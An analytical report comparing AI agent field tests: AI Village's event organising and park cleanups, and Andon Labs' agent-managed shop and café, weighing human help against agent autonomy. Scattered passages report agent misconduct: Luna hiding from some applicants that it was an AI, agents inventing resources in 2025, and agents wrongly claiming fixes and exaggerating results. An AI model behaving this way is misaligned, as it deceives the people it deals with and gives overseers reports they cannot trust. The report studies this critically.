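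During the week, the agents wrote documents and Schiavo did the physical work. GPT-5.5 produced schedules, food plans, signs, instructions for volunteers and a ranking of journalists, and there was soon more material than anyone could use. Schiavo asked for less duplication, and the agents reduced the planning documents to one main file. She also talked them out of a rule against QR codes on printed material. She shopped at Costco, took the printing to FedEx after her home printer broke, and on Friday tested the Wi-Fi, projector, microphones and guest software at the venue.

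A fifth agent, Claude Fable 5, joined on the second day and did some of the most useful work. It reviewed the materials as "Sam", a shy guest with little technical knowledge who wouldn't ask for help. It found a broken web page, a schedule sign with outdated times and an activity table where Sam would have got stuck. According to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*, another model-written summary, the agent also found a poster whose QR codes had vanished when the file was converted for printing. Fable then built two of the evening's main attractions, including a "wall" where guests could post short texts from their phones.

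Fable was unavailable for the event. On 12 June, the day before, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic responded by disabling it for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The other agents quickly divided up its remaining duties. Most of its work was already done, so losing it earlier in the week would have been much more disruptive.

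#### The night itself

Two of Schiavo's friends came to help with the games, and Opus wrote them a one-page guide within minutes of her asking. Gemini announced the same guide immediately afterwards, one of several times that day when two agents did the same job. Shortly before the doors opened, Gemini cleared test messages from the wall but missed two spam messages. Opus noticed them, but Gemini had paused and could not respond. An older Gemini model following from another chat room removed them.

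The live programme was the weakest part. When Schiavo cued Opus to welcome the guests, Opus was writing its memory notes and took 69 seconds to respond. The agents then had to repeat their lines because they had left out the command that turned text into speech. Kimi spoke only after Schiavo called it twice. In the next item, GPT-5.5 started before Opus had introduced it, and Kimi fell silent again. Schiavo prompted Kimi twice, then suggested that the others improvise, and Opus filled the silence with a joke. Two days earlier, in a chat room with nobody waiting, the same four agents had rehearsed this item without mistakes in under two and a half minutes.

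A guest called Toshi told the agents that the evening felt like a generic "AI creativity lab". Opus replied that the agents had planned cautiously because they couldn't see the room and wanted to avoid failing in front of people. Toshi also held up a coat hanger, which none of the agents recognised. Gemini called it a utility knife, GPT-5.5 a piece of cloth or a strap, and Opus a blank white rectangle. In a review afterwards, one agent asked for a real way to perceive the room and a rule for what to do if another agent went quiet for about 30 seconds.

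The guests who came did take part, and the wall collected 13 contributions. But there were only 15 guests, against more than 70 sign-ups.

### What changed between the two events

| Stage | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target and money | 100 guests; an invented budget | No number set; a real budget of $1,000 |
| Venue | Eight emails and no booking, then a park at the operator's suggestion | Chosen from two that the organiser offered; booked on the first day |
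| Host | A volunteer who answered the agents' tweet | The same person, assigned by the operator for a week |
| Sign-ups | Broken forms; eight known two days before | A working page; more than 70 |
| Materials | Late slides, a useless QR code, an error in the story | Several errors found and corrected before the event |
| Live part | Agents mostly answered in a chat | Agents spoke to the room, with late and missed cues |
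| Food | A failed order, then pizza by luck | Shopping by the organiser, and a cake |
| Guests | 23 | 15 |

The account of the 2026 event describes no invented resources like the budget, phone and 93 contacts of 2025, and no false belief that misled the group for days. Better models probably explain much of the change. AI Village blamed o3 in particular for what the agents made up in 2025, and o3 was not on the 2026 team. But the newer agents also had less reason to invent resources, because they had a real budget from the first message and Schiavo could make phone calls.

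Checking also improved, and the evidence for better models is stronger here. In 2025 people usually found the mistakes. A viewer reported the broken form, and Schiavo discovered the faulty slide in front of an audience. In 2026 the agents found mistakes days before any guest could. Opus caught the wrong street, and Fable found the activity table that would have left a guest stuck. Schiavo was there to check the agents' work, but the summary credits the agents with these finds.

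In both years, agents were unavailable when they were needed. In 2025 they were offline while their host waited 28 hours for instructions, and in 2026 Opus was busy with its notes when she gave the cue, which delayed a welcome speech by 69 seconds. The first delay did more damage, but both arose because the system ran the agents on its own timetable. AI Digest could fix much of this by keeping agents online around the event and postponing note-writing during live items. Poor vision was also a problem in both years. In 2025 most of the agents failed the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and o3's poster for the event was a solid block of yellow.

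Some problems were new because the second event required more of the agents. Missing a spoken cue was one, since the agents hadn't had to take turns speaking to a room in 2025. Losing a model overnight was also new, and the agents couldn't have prevented it, however skilled they were. An operator can reduce that risk by making sure another agent can take over each task.

### Why fewer guests do not show less ability

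The agents had more time to find guests in 2025 than in 2026. In 2025 they spent most of their month without a venue, but they had already announced the event, and people could sign up while the agents looked for a list that didn't exist. In 2026 the agents had five days between the first message and the event. The 2025 event was held outdoors on a Wednesday evening and featured a story, while the 2026 event was held in a hired venue on a Saturday night and featured demonstrations.

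Novelty probably helped the 2025 event attract guests. AI Village later called it the first event organised by AI, and people who came out of curiosity had less reason to attend another a year later. Schiavo's acquaintances made up much of the 2025 audience. Some may have come for her sake or because they already followed AI closely, and neither reason depends much on the agents' skill.

The agents were also less free to advertise in 2026. By then AI Digest required them to get approval before contacting strangers, whereas in 2025 Sonnet promoted the event on Twitter and the agents wrote to venues themselves. AI Digest's own publicity partly replaced the agents' in 2026, and sign-ups reached 37 after its newsletter went out on the first night. Some readers may have signed up to show support without a firm plan to attend, which would help explain why so many stayed away.

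Sign-ups understated attendance at the first event and overstated it at the second. In 2025 the agents knew of eight sign-ups two days before the event, and 23 people came. In 2026 they had more than 70 sign-ups, and 15 people came. People can sign up on a free event page without committing to attend, and friends of the host can walk into a park without signing up. The number of sign-ups is therefore weak evidence of an agent's ability to attract attendees unless it is clear who signed up, how they heard about the event and what they would lose by staying at home.

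The weather, a competing party or a few friends coming together could also explain much of the eight-guest difference between the two events. It would take several events with similar notice, publicity and venues to show whether newer agents attract more people. Neither group of agents came close to drawing a large audience, even in a city where unusually many people find AI agents interesting.

### Why smoother logistics do not show more autonomy

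The greatest improvement was in the venue, which was also where the agents received the most additional help. In 2025 they had to find a place themselves and failed. In 2026 they picked one of two places that Schiavo already knew, and she signed for it. The agents may have become much better at approaching venues, but they didn't have to approach any for the 2026 event.

The other offline steps were similar. The agents worked out what to print and wrote a plan for the room, and Schiavo got the materials printed and tested the room. When her printer broke, she found another one without needing instructions. An organiser with her experience also prevents problems that never appear in a log, for instance by suggesting only venues likely to accept a booking at five days' notice. The event also doesn't show whether the agents' plans would have been good enough for a less experienced helper.

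The 2025 agents recruited people more independently than the 2026 agents did. They asked strangers to host, and three people agreed, although all three had either already signed up or seen the agents' tweet. Their recruiting belongs on rung 4 of the ladder of autonomy, where agents find outsiders themselves. In 2026, AI Digest supplied the main helper before the work began, and she brought two friends, so that event is on rung 3.

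The agents of 2025 relied on help from viewers and an operator, so it would also be wrong to call them more autonomous overall. Viewers offered to make their calls, coached them through website checks and taught them to paste a link, and the operator ended their venue search. Much of this help was unplanned and came when the agents were stuck. The agents of 2026 had far more planned support and seem to have needed unplanned help far less often in their digital work. That advance matters for a forecast about agents that will work with a capable person. For a forecast about agents that must find their own venue and host, the failed search of 2025 is still the more relevant test, though the models that failed it are now old.

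## Volunteer park cleanups arranged by agents in February 2026

Between the two events in San Francisco, the AI Village agents attempted an offline goal without an assigned organiser. AI Digest told them to "adopt a park and get it cleaned", and they had five working days, 9 to 13 February 2026. By Friday they had 13 sign-ups for two parks, and one of the volunteers had cleaned a third park, in Philadelphia, on her own initiative. The main cleanup was planned for Saturday in Devoe Park in New York. AI Digest later told the agents that it had happened, but neither its message nor its summaries give the attendance.

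Most of the details come from AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a summary that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and that may contain errors. The summary covers the project only up to Friday, so its praise for "successfully recruiting real humans to clean a park" is based on the sign-ups and the Philadelphia cleanup.

A park cleanup has fewer requirements than an event in a hired room. The park is free to use, nobody has to perform, and AI Digest set no minimum number of volunteers, so one person with a few rubbish bags could have met the goal. But a cleanup also gives people less reason to come. The agents were asking strangers to pick up litter on Saturday, February 14, which was Valentine's Day.

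### Choosing parks from complaint data

The agents began with records from 311, the service that residents of many American cities use to report problems such as litter. They picked Devoe Park in the Bronx, which had 260 litter complaints, and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco, which had 23 rubbish-related cases in 30 days. They had held their 2025 story event at Mission Dolores Park.

The 260 complaints cited for Devoe Park came from its whole zip code, according to a message from Claude Haiku 4.5, so many of them may have been about the surrounding streets. Complaint data also can't show whether anyone nearby would help, or whether somebody already looks after the park.

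Some years earlier, Norwood News reported that a local group, Friends of Devoe Park, met at the park one November Saturday to clean up and plant crocus bulbs as part of its regular work. Through City Parks Foundation's *It's My Park*, approved volunteer projects in New York can also get tools, supplies, help with publicity and a listing on the city parks department's online events calendar. AI Digest's summary mentions no contact between the agents and either organisation. If the Friends were still active in 2026, a reply from them could have brought in people who lived nearby and owned litter pickers.

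### How the volunteers came

Several agents filed requests for human helpers at both parks, and nobody responded over the next few days. It is unclear how many people saw these requests.

Meanwhile the agents wrote safety protocols, templates for collecting evidence and a system for registering volunteers. The registration form took hours. The agents couldn't work out which of them had created it or how to open the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept posting links that didn't work. They had made similar mistakes with their forms in 2025. They also planned to advertise through Twitter accounts that turned out not to exist or not to be visible to the public. This mattered because a tweet had found them their host the year before.

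The agents' articles about litter worked better. Claude Opus 4.6 reported that one person who signed up for the Mission Dolores cleanup had mentioned the article on why parks stay dirty. This is only one volunteer's comment, but it links the agents' writing to a stranger's decision to sign up.

The most important recruit was Alice, who wrote under the name "bearsharktopus-dev". She offered to spread the word on Tumblr, where she described the project as what she had always wanted AI to be, a machine that could inspire people to do nice things. She later gathered a group of four for Devoe Park. On Thursday AI Digest counted six volunteers for Devoe Park and three for Mission Dolores. By the end of Friday, Devoe Park had ten and Mission Dolores still had three. Alice's group may account for the whole increase, since it was also four people.

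The volunteers arranged the details among themselves in a GitHub discussion thread. On Friday, Alice joked there that the robots still had to figure out that everyone was coming at noon on Saturday. The agents had attracted the volunteers but did not yet know when the event would start. Many of the ten volunteers probably already followed AI or knew someone who did, since few people in the Bronx would look for a park cleanup on a site for software developers.

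### Formal requests and volunteers who chose themselves

AI Digest concludes that people take part more readily when they choose to than when agents formally ask them. This is plausible because a request for a helper begins by asking for work, whereas an article gives readers a reason to care, and those who then get in touch are already willing. But the two approaches may have reached audiences of very different sizes, and a request seen by 20 people could easily fail where a popular Tumblr post would succeed. The result is stronger evidence that agents can work with people who come to them than it is that formal requests don't work.

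A fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders a few weeks later also relied on an enthusiast whom the agents had not sought out and would have struggled to replace. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, also machine-written, describes a campaign with 29 web pages, two videos and two games. Its 17 donors gave $510, about a quarter of what the agents had raised in their first year. Donations depended heavily on people who found the campaign on their own. One of them, the enthusiast known as Minuteandone, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had treated as impossible, and pointed out broken links and a misleading thank-you letter.

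The agents had attracted more people when taking part was easier. According to AI Digest, in 2025, after viewers had lost access to the group chat, the agents recruited 39 participants for an experiment, and their most popular blog gained 98 subscribers in a week. Subscribing to a blog takes much less time than travelling to a cleanup and spending half a day there. The projects also differed in other ways, but forecasters should be cautious about assuming that an agent's online followers will volunteer in person.

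AI Digest's rules also limited recruitment. During a project on acts of kindness in late 2025, some people had regarded the agents' thank-you emails as spam, and AI Digest then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. The agents had no tool for requesting approval to contact strangers until April 2026, so in February they probably had no regular way to get an exception. A human organiser would have written to schools, churches and residents' groups near the park on the first day.

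The rules don't explain everything, however. Kozobarich observed that even within the rules, the agents worked harder on proving that the fundraiser was genuine than on reaching donors. Similarly, in February they had a system for monitoring volunteers before they had a working form.

### Errors that could have spoiled the day

Two days before the cleanup, Gemini 3 Pro found that all the documents for Devoe Park gave the wrong address, which led to Fort Independence Park, three miles away. Volunteers who didn't live nearby would probably have put that address into a map rather than going by the park's name.

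The agents had copied the address into dozens of files across several projects, so they had to correct it dozens of times. They also often wrongly believed that they had fixed a fault or submitted a "pull request", which is a proposed change on GitHub that somebody then has to accept. The following week they disagreed about whether one pull request existed, because only agents who were logged in could see it.

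On Friday, the agents had to correct the date in the calendar file again. Volunteers use this file to add the event to their own calendars, so anyone who had already downloaded it would have kept the wrong date until somebody told them. The agents sent confirmation emails, but spam filters caught many of them, so the correction might never have reached the people who needed it. However, the volunteers in the GitHub thread had already agreed on the day and time.

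San Francisco's parks department told the agents that it needed three to four weeks to coordinate a cleanup. Such requirements are common. The City of Boston, for example, tells residents to plan a cleanup at least a month ahead. The agents had five days, so even an enquiry in the first hour would have been too late for that week. With only three volunteers for Mission Dolores, they postponed that cleanup and concentrated on Devoe Park.

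The postponed cleanup was unlikely to happen because AI Digest usually gives the agents a new goal every Monday. Three or four weeks later they would have been working on something else, and none would have had a reason to write to the department again. By the following Thursday, the calendar file for Mission Dolores was marked as cancelled. An agent that works for one client on one project wouldn't have this problem, but it would still have to wait for the city.

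### The cleanup in Philadelphia

On Thursday Alice cleaned a park in Philadelphia. She sent before-and-after photographs and a detailed report to the project. Her cleanup was the best-documented physical result of the week, and it happened in a city the agents hadn't chosen.

The agents can arguably be credited with the cleanup. The goal was to get a park cleaned, without specifying which one, and a park was cleaner at the end of the week. According to AI Digest, the agents' articles inspired the volunteer to go. She had also publicly praised the project beforehand, and she would have had little reason to send the agents a report if her cleanup had been unrelated to them.

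But the agents did almost none of the organising. They didn't pick the park, suggest a time, tell her what to bring or find anyone to go with her. They also didn't know she would do it, so they couldn't have promised it to anybody. The Philadelphia cleanup shows that their writing could move a sympathetic reader to act, but it's hardly any evidence of whether they could get a particular park cleaned on a particular day, which is what most people who give an agent such a goal would want. Whether it would count as a success in a forecasting question depends on how the question defines the agents' contribution.

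The Devoe Park cleanup is a stronger case for the agents. They chose the park and advertised the cleanup, and people signed up. If those people then cleaned the park, the agents deserve credit for the cleanup, even though the volunteers largely directed themselves. Alice's publicity is harder to classify. It was partly an intervention because she offered it unprompted, but she was spreading the agents' own articles.

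It is easy to leave this kind of help out of a record. In their survey of field tests, Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in the AI Village as "setup-only", meaning that people set up the test and then left the agents to work alone. That may fairly describe AI Digest's staff during the cleanup project, but it leaves out Alice, who did more for the cleanup than any staff member is known to have done. A forecaster who relied on that label would expect the next team of agents to succeed without someone like her.

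### What happened on Saturday

The best evidence that the Devoe Park cleanup took place is a message in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026). On Monday 16 February, a staff member, Shoshannah, told the agents that their "park cleanup events happened over the weekend" and that they could wrap up the project. She didn't mention who had come, what they had cleaned or whether they had posted photographs. She also wrote "events", although the agents had postponed one of the two. She may have been going by the schedule rather than a report from the park.

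Two later pieces of evidence weakly support her message. On Thursday the agents added "Devoe metrics" to their project files, which suggests that they had figures of some kind. They also published a toolkit for organising cleanups, which they said was based on real experience at Devoe Park. The toolkit is weak evidence, since agents in the Village have exaggerated their results before. Still, together with the staff message, this evidence makes it likely that at least a few people cleaned Devoe Park that weekend.

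Any attendance figure is a guess. If the ten volunteers had turned up at the same rate as people who signed up for the June 2026 event, only two would have come. But Alice's group of four had arranged to come together, and others had confirmed by name the day before, which people who click a button on an event page seldom do. Anything from two to ten would be unsurprising, and a few more people could have come without signing up.

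The agents' goal also included adopting a park, which suggests looking after it for longer than a weekend. By the spring they had added a general guide to community projects and a digital archive of their "park cleanup era". No second cleanup appears in the summaries of the following week or the fundraiser.

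## A San Francisco shop with an agent as manager

The agents behind the park cleanup needed unpaid volunteers for one Saturday, while an agent managing a shop needs people to work every day but can pay them. In 2026 Andon Labs, which had already helped run the office shop in Project Vend, made an agent called Luna the manager of a shop in San Francisco. Luna found contractors, hired staff and opened the shop, Andon Market, on 1 April. It then let one employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts before people at the lab told it to look up its own rules. By mid-September the shop had not made a profit.

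Most of the detailed evidence comes from Andon Labs' own blog posts, conversation logs and interviews. A few reporters and a blogger who visited the shop mostly confirm that it was quiet and that Luna was an undemanding boss, but visitors couldn't see how much the lab was helping.

### Luna's resources and the lab's duties

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for a shop in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco. It gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate credit card, internet access and instructions to open a store and turn a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that Luna also had a phone, an email account and security cameras. Rent alone comes to $270,000 over three years, so the shop needed substantial sales to last until the end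 of its lease.

Luna has run on several models. SFist (2026) reported that it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. Andon Labs says it ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, and in July it ran on Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Sonnet 4.6 in its report on the dismissal, probably because earlier coverage did. The shop's record is therefore better evidence about agents of this kind in 2026 than about any one model.

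People at the lab obtained the permits and handled formal personnel matters, such as arranging pay when Luna cancelled a shift, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian news site that summarised Bloomberg's reporting. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, was Luna's main human contact. Software checked Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerted the lab when Luna broke one, and lab staff could then step in over Slack. Lukas Petersson, one of the two founders, said the lab would also stop an illegal or unethical decision.

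This set-up puts the shop on rung 4 of the ladder of autonomy. It also limits what we can learn from the hiring, because applicants were deciding whether to take a job with an unusual manager at a company that guaranteed their wages. Far fewer might accept work from an agent with no company behind it.

### Finding contractors and staff

Luna looked for painters and other contractors on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also commissioned a muralist to paint the shop's logo, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. It registered the business for rubbish collection and arranged for a security system.

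The AI Village agents of 2025 never managed to book a venue. Luna did better, probably in part because it ran on newer models, but it could also make phone calls and pay people, which those agents couldn't. Contractors on Yelp want work, and if one doesn't answer, an agent can try the next. Hiring people who want the work and are easy to replace is the easiest kind of offline step for an agent to arrange, and a forecaster should expect a current agent with a phone and a budget to manage it.

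Luna then advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, although they might have been the most interested in working for an AI. Fortune says Luna hired two full-time workers. In August, an employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had worked there part-time from the start and was one of three people Luna had hired before the dismissal. The third may have joined later, and the accounts also differ on who worked full-time.

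The requests for park volunteers had gone unanswered, whereas Luna could choose among applicants. Wages are the most obvious explanation. We don't know how many applicants dropped out after learning that the manager was an AI agent, and some may not have learned this in time to decide whether to withdraw.

Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one of them remarked that she couldn't see its face, it replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" But it didn't tell others because it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the lab's launch post. Recruiting might take longer if an operator required its agent to say in the job advert that it is an AI, but Luna's results don't show how much longer.

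Luna hired staff but forgot to schedule them. SFist reports that this happened on opening day. Claw Times, citing Business Insider, places it on the day after the grand opening and says Luna had to email employees to ask whether anybody could come in. The two accounts probably describe the same error. Luna also planned too few staff for busy weekends, and changed the plan after the lab's team discussed it with the agent. Drawing up a rota for two or three people is a digital task that should be easy for a model that can write complex software. But nothing in the task prompts the agent to do it, and the mistake becomes visible only when the shop should already be open.

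### Managing people from a chat window

The employees greet customers and restock the shelves. To buy something, a customer picks up a phone in the shop and speaks to Luna (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna gives the staff tasks over Slack, reacts to sales and asks for photographs of the shop. It can also look at still images from a security camera.

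Luna's buying was erratic. Its best-known mistake is in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions large unnecessary orders. Luna could also be wrong about its own stock. In a phone interview with NBC, it explained why it had chosen a certain brand of tea, then emailed within minutes to admit the mistake: "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." Moneywise retells this episode. Claudius had also made things up in Project Vend, so the problem persisted in newer models, although Luna corrected itself quickly.

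Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. Forgetting harms a manager's work more than an event organiser's, because an event is over in a week or a month, while a manager has to remember an employee's earlier late arrivals to recognise a pattern.

This may explain why Luna was strict about some things and lax about others. When the camera showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook. Petersson said this felt dystopian. One picture is enough to show that someone is on the phone, but a manager has to keep count to notice persistent lateness.

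An incident in July suggests that the lateness problem wasn't limited to one employee's record or one model. By then Luna was running on Fable 5, a more capable model, and News Anyway places the incident after the dismissal. An employee wrote that they would be half an hour late, went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the delay as "no issue", though the shop could have lost sales while it was closed.

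The staff disagreed about what it was like to work for Luna. The part-timer told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". According to the Russian magazine Profile's summary of a TIME article, another employee told TIME that he also thought Luna lenient, but that he found the arrangement disgusting and was there because he needed a job. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* attributes similar words to "other workers", which may exaggerate how widely the staff shared his view. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives a third verdict, "kind, but sometimes dumb", which covers the lab's café in Stockholm as well as the shop.

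These comments suggest that pay can keep people working for an agent they dislike or barely notice. They give less reason to expect that those people will do the work on time.

### The dismissal

Luna wrote the staff handbook after somebody asked whether the shop had any basic rules. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder, this was six days before Luna hired the employee it later dismissed. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and at that rate someone would usually reach three late arrivals within about four shifts. But Luna lost track of the handbook, gave no warning and formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals.

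Luna's messages to the employee may have made the rule harder to apply. One morning the employee said they would arrive at 10:45, and Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" because the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08. (This may be the Sunday when they were working alone and opened 68 minutes late, since 11:08 is 68 minutes after ten.) The rule covered only unexcused late arrivals, and the employee could reasonably have thought that Luna had excused this one. The employee also bought personal snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

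The lab's staff initiated the dismissal. They told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the handbook and proposed a documented verbal warning. It argued that dismissal would be premature because no earlier formal step was on file, but offered to go further if the lab saw a reason to which it was giving too little weight.

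A staff member at the lab told Luna that several formal conversations with the employee had already taken place in person, and asked it to consider whether the shop was the right place for them. Luna then recommended parting ways. Petersson conceded to TIME that the question had been a leading one. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised them to do so in a conversation, which a human had to hold.

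In one more incident before the employee's job ended, they messaged Luna while working alone to say they were going out and would be back soon. Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave," and asked them to turn back if they had already gone. At 16:10 the camera showed an empty shop with its door open. Luna told "the Board", its name for the people overseeing it, that this strengthened the case for dismissing the employee, which had already been approved. The shop was relying on a worker it had decided to dismiss, with apparently nobody else on site. A careful manager would have arranged a replacement or a second person for those shifts.

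Some reports credit Luna with more than the logs support. Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*, a Swedish article based on Business Insider's reporting, says Luna had given several warnings and offered extra training over several months. But Luna wrote in a message that there was no formal step on file, and it had not known about the formal conversations that had taken place. Perrigo (2026) broke the story in TIME with *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, a headline that also makes the decision sound more independent than it was.

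The lab intervened at least three times, by the definition this kind of record needs. It told Luna to look for the rules, gave it facts about the employee that it lacked, and pressed it to reconsider a milder answer. Luna's contribution was to weigh evidence that people had put together. Its first proposal, a verbal warning, was arguably fairer given the information it had, so the episode doesn't show poor judgement. The episode suggests that without the prompts, the employee would have kept arriving late for some time.

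#### The same case put to seven models

Andon Labs reran the dismissal decision with seven leading AI models. The most advanced ones made the same choice as Luna, and weaker ones were more hesitant. The lab concluded that most models would have done the same.

That is useful evidence that Luna's recommendation wasn't a fluke. But the original decision followed a leading question from the operator, and a model that agrees may be showing deference rather than managerial judgement. Each model in a replay also starts with a situation that somebody has already recognised as a problem. Luna's failure came earlier, in the weeks when it answered each message politely without considering them together. To test for that, the lab would have to run each model through the whole period and see when, if ever, it raised the problem unprompted.

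Petersson expects the leniency to fade, and this worries him. He told reporters that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Forecasts that rely on the slow dismissal could therefore soon be out of date. A more goal-driven model might enforce the rota and sell more, or it might drive away staff who stay partly because the job is easy.

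### Where the money went

The shop's account fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. That is a drop of $38,814. In late April, bzh.life had put the shop's losses at about $13,000.

The balance fell by about five months' rent ($37,500). If the rent came out of this account, sales must have paid for nearly everything else, including stock, wages and the painters. That seems unlikely, because visitors saw few customers in the shop. If the lab paid the rent or the wages separately, the project cost much more than the fall in the balance. But some of the missing money presumably went into candles and books that the shop can still sell.

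Luna's April estimate that the shop would break even at about $500 a day, or $3,500 a week, also looks low. Rent takes roughly $1,730 of the weekly amount, which leaves about $32 for each of the 56 weekly opening hours listed on Andon Market's website. One assistant's wages in San Francisco would use up most of this, and if the $500 means sales rather than profit on sales, Luna would still have to pay for the goods. The estimate works only if the lab covers some of the costs.

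Shortly after the opening, Luna predicted that the shop would turn a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. In mid-September, News Anyway reported that the shop had sales but no profit. A reporter from SFGate, a local news site, visited that month. The headline of Slashdot's post about the visit, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), continues "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". If the account kept falling at its average rate of about $7,800 a month, the money would run out around April 2027, long before the lease ends. It might last longer, because the average includes the one-time cost of fitting out the shop.

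The visits suggest that trade was slow from the beginning. In April, iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* described few customers and two employees who didn't seem to be doing anything. Some of the people Axios met there had come because they had heard about the experiment. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing, but that curiosity about AI would not sustain a three-year lease. It said it had started a book club and agreed to sell local artists' work on consignment.

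OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes significant financial harm to the agent's decisions. The shop had been losing money since the spring, but the entry's title says the case led to financial losses, which could suggest that the dismissal caused them. Andon Labs itself blames the falling balance partly on lenient management and limited business sense. That is plausible, but a competent human might also struggle to sell candles and art prints at that rent.

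### A test of autonomy or an advertisement

The founders say that profit was never their goal. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) reports that Axel Backlund, the other founder, told ABC News they wanted to see how models behave in situations that will become common. He and Petersson didn't expect the business to be lucrative, and the store's lead employee told Axios in April that they weren't pushing sales. They had good reason to expect a loss. Andon Labs had written in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses by themselves and that none had made a meaningful profit, even with regular intervention.

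Barmann (2026) is harsher in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. He sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup behind it, and admits that his article helps do so. The dismissal was good publicity, and the lab announced it as the first such dismissal it knew of.

Both views can be right, and the publicity matters to a forecaster mainly because it distorts the evidence. It brings in customers an ordinary new shop wouldn't get, so Luna's sales probably overstate what an unknown agent would achieve. It also gives the lab a reason to publish the most striking episodes. But many of the published details are unflattering, including the lost handbook, the 11 late arrivals that Luna never recorded and the leading question. A company that only wanted to advertise its agent would have left these out, so they deserve more trust than general statements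 about autonomy.

One such statement is Petersson's description, in Fortune, of businesses with zero human "decision-makers". According to the shop's logs, a lab employee regularly gave Luna instructions. The lab employee's questions shaped the dismissal decision, and this was probably not the only time. Without a count of these instructions, nobody outside the lab can tell how much of the shop's ordinary running depended on them. A similar agent left to run a shop alone would probably do worse than Luna.

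The lab's restraint may have had the opposite effect, because it wanted to observe Luna and so could let an employee open late repeatedly and treat the result as a finding. An owner who needed the shop's income would have complained in the first week, set up a simple program to count late arrivals and perhaps banned further candle orders. Andon Market is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do under an owner who needed the shop to make a profit.

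## A Stockholm café with an agent as manager

Seventeen days after opening its San Francisco shop, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona as its manager. A café is harder to organise than a gift shop because food spoils, bakeries stop taking orders at a fixed hour, and Swedish law requires registration before the café starts selling. Mona completed most of the paperwork and hired two baristas, but it ordered food poorly from the start. By November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. It is hard to tell how much Mona's management contributed to the low sales, because the café was also difficult to find and had lost its novelty.

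### Mona and the people around it

The lab found premises in the residential district of Vasastan and gave Mona the lease and some starting capital. According to the news agency AP, the lab told Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini, reportedly version 3.1 Pro (Qahwa World, *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*). By June the lab had switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare the two models, and Mona later moved to a newer OpenAI model.

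Mona wakes about every 30 minutes, reviews its tasks, answers email, makes decisions and goes dormant again, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). One visitor emailed it about the café's poor signage and left before getting a reply. Customers can also call Mona from a telephone on the wall, but nothing happened when a reporter picked it up in June.

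The reporter's account, Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, has the best detail on the hiring. The first line of Mona's job advert said that an AI was doing the hiring, and about 30 people applied, some of them with doctorates. Luna had hidden this from some applicants in San Francisco, so it was unclear from that shop whether openness would put people off. In Stockholm, Mona was open and still had plenty of applicants to choose from, although the novelty may have attracted some of them. Mona chose people who could make coffee. According to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*, it invited candidates to in-person interviews, which it could not have attended, but ended up interviewing them remotely.

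An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side. She rarely comes by, because the lab wants to see Mona manage without her. The café therefore belongs on rung 4 of the ladder of autonomy, like the shop.

### Permits, contracts and an inspection

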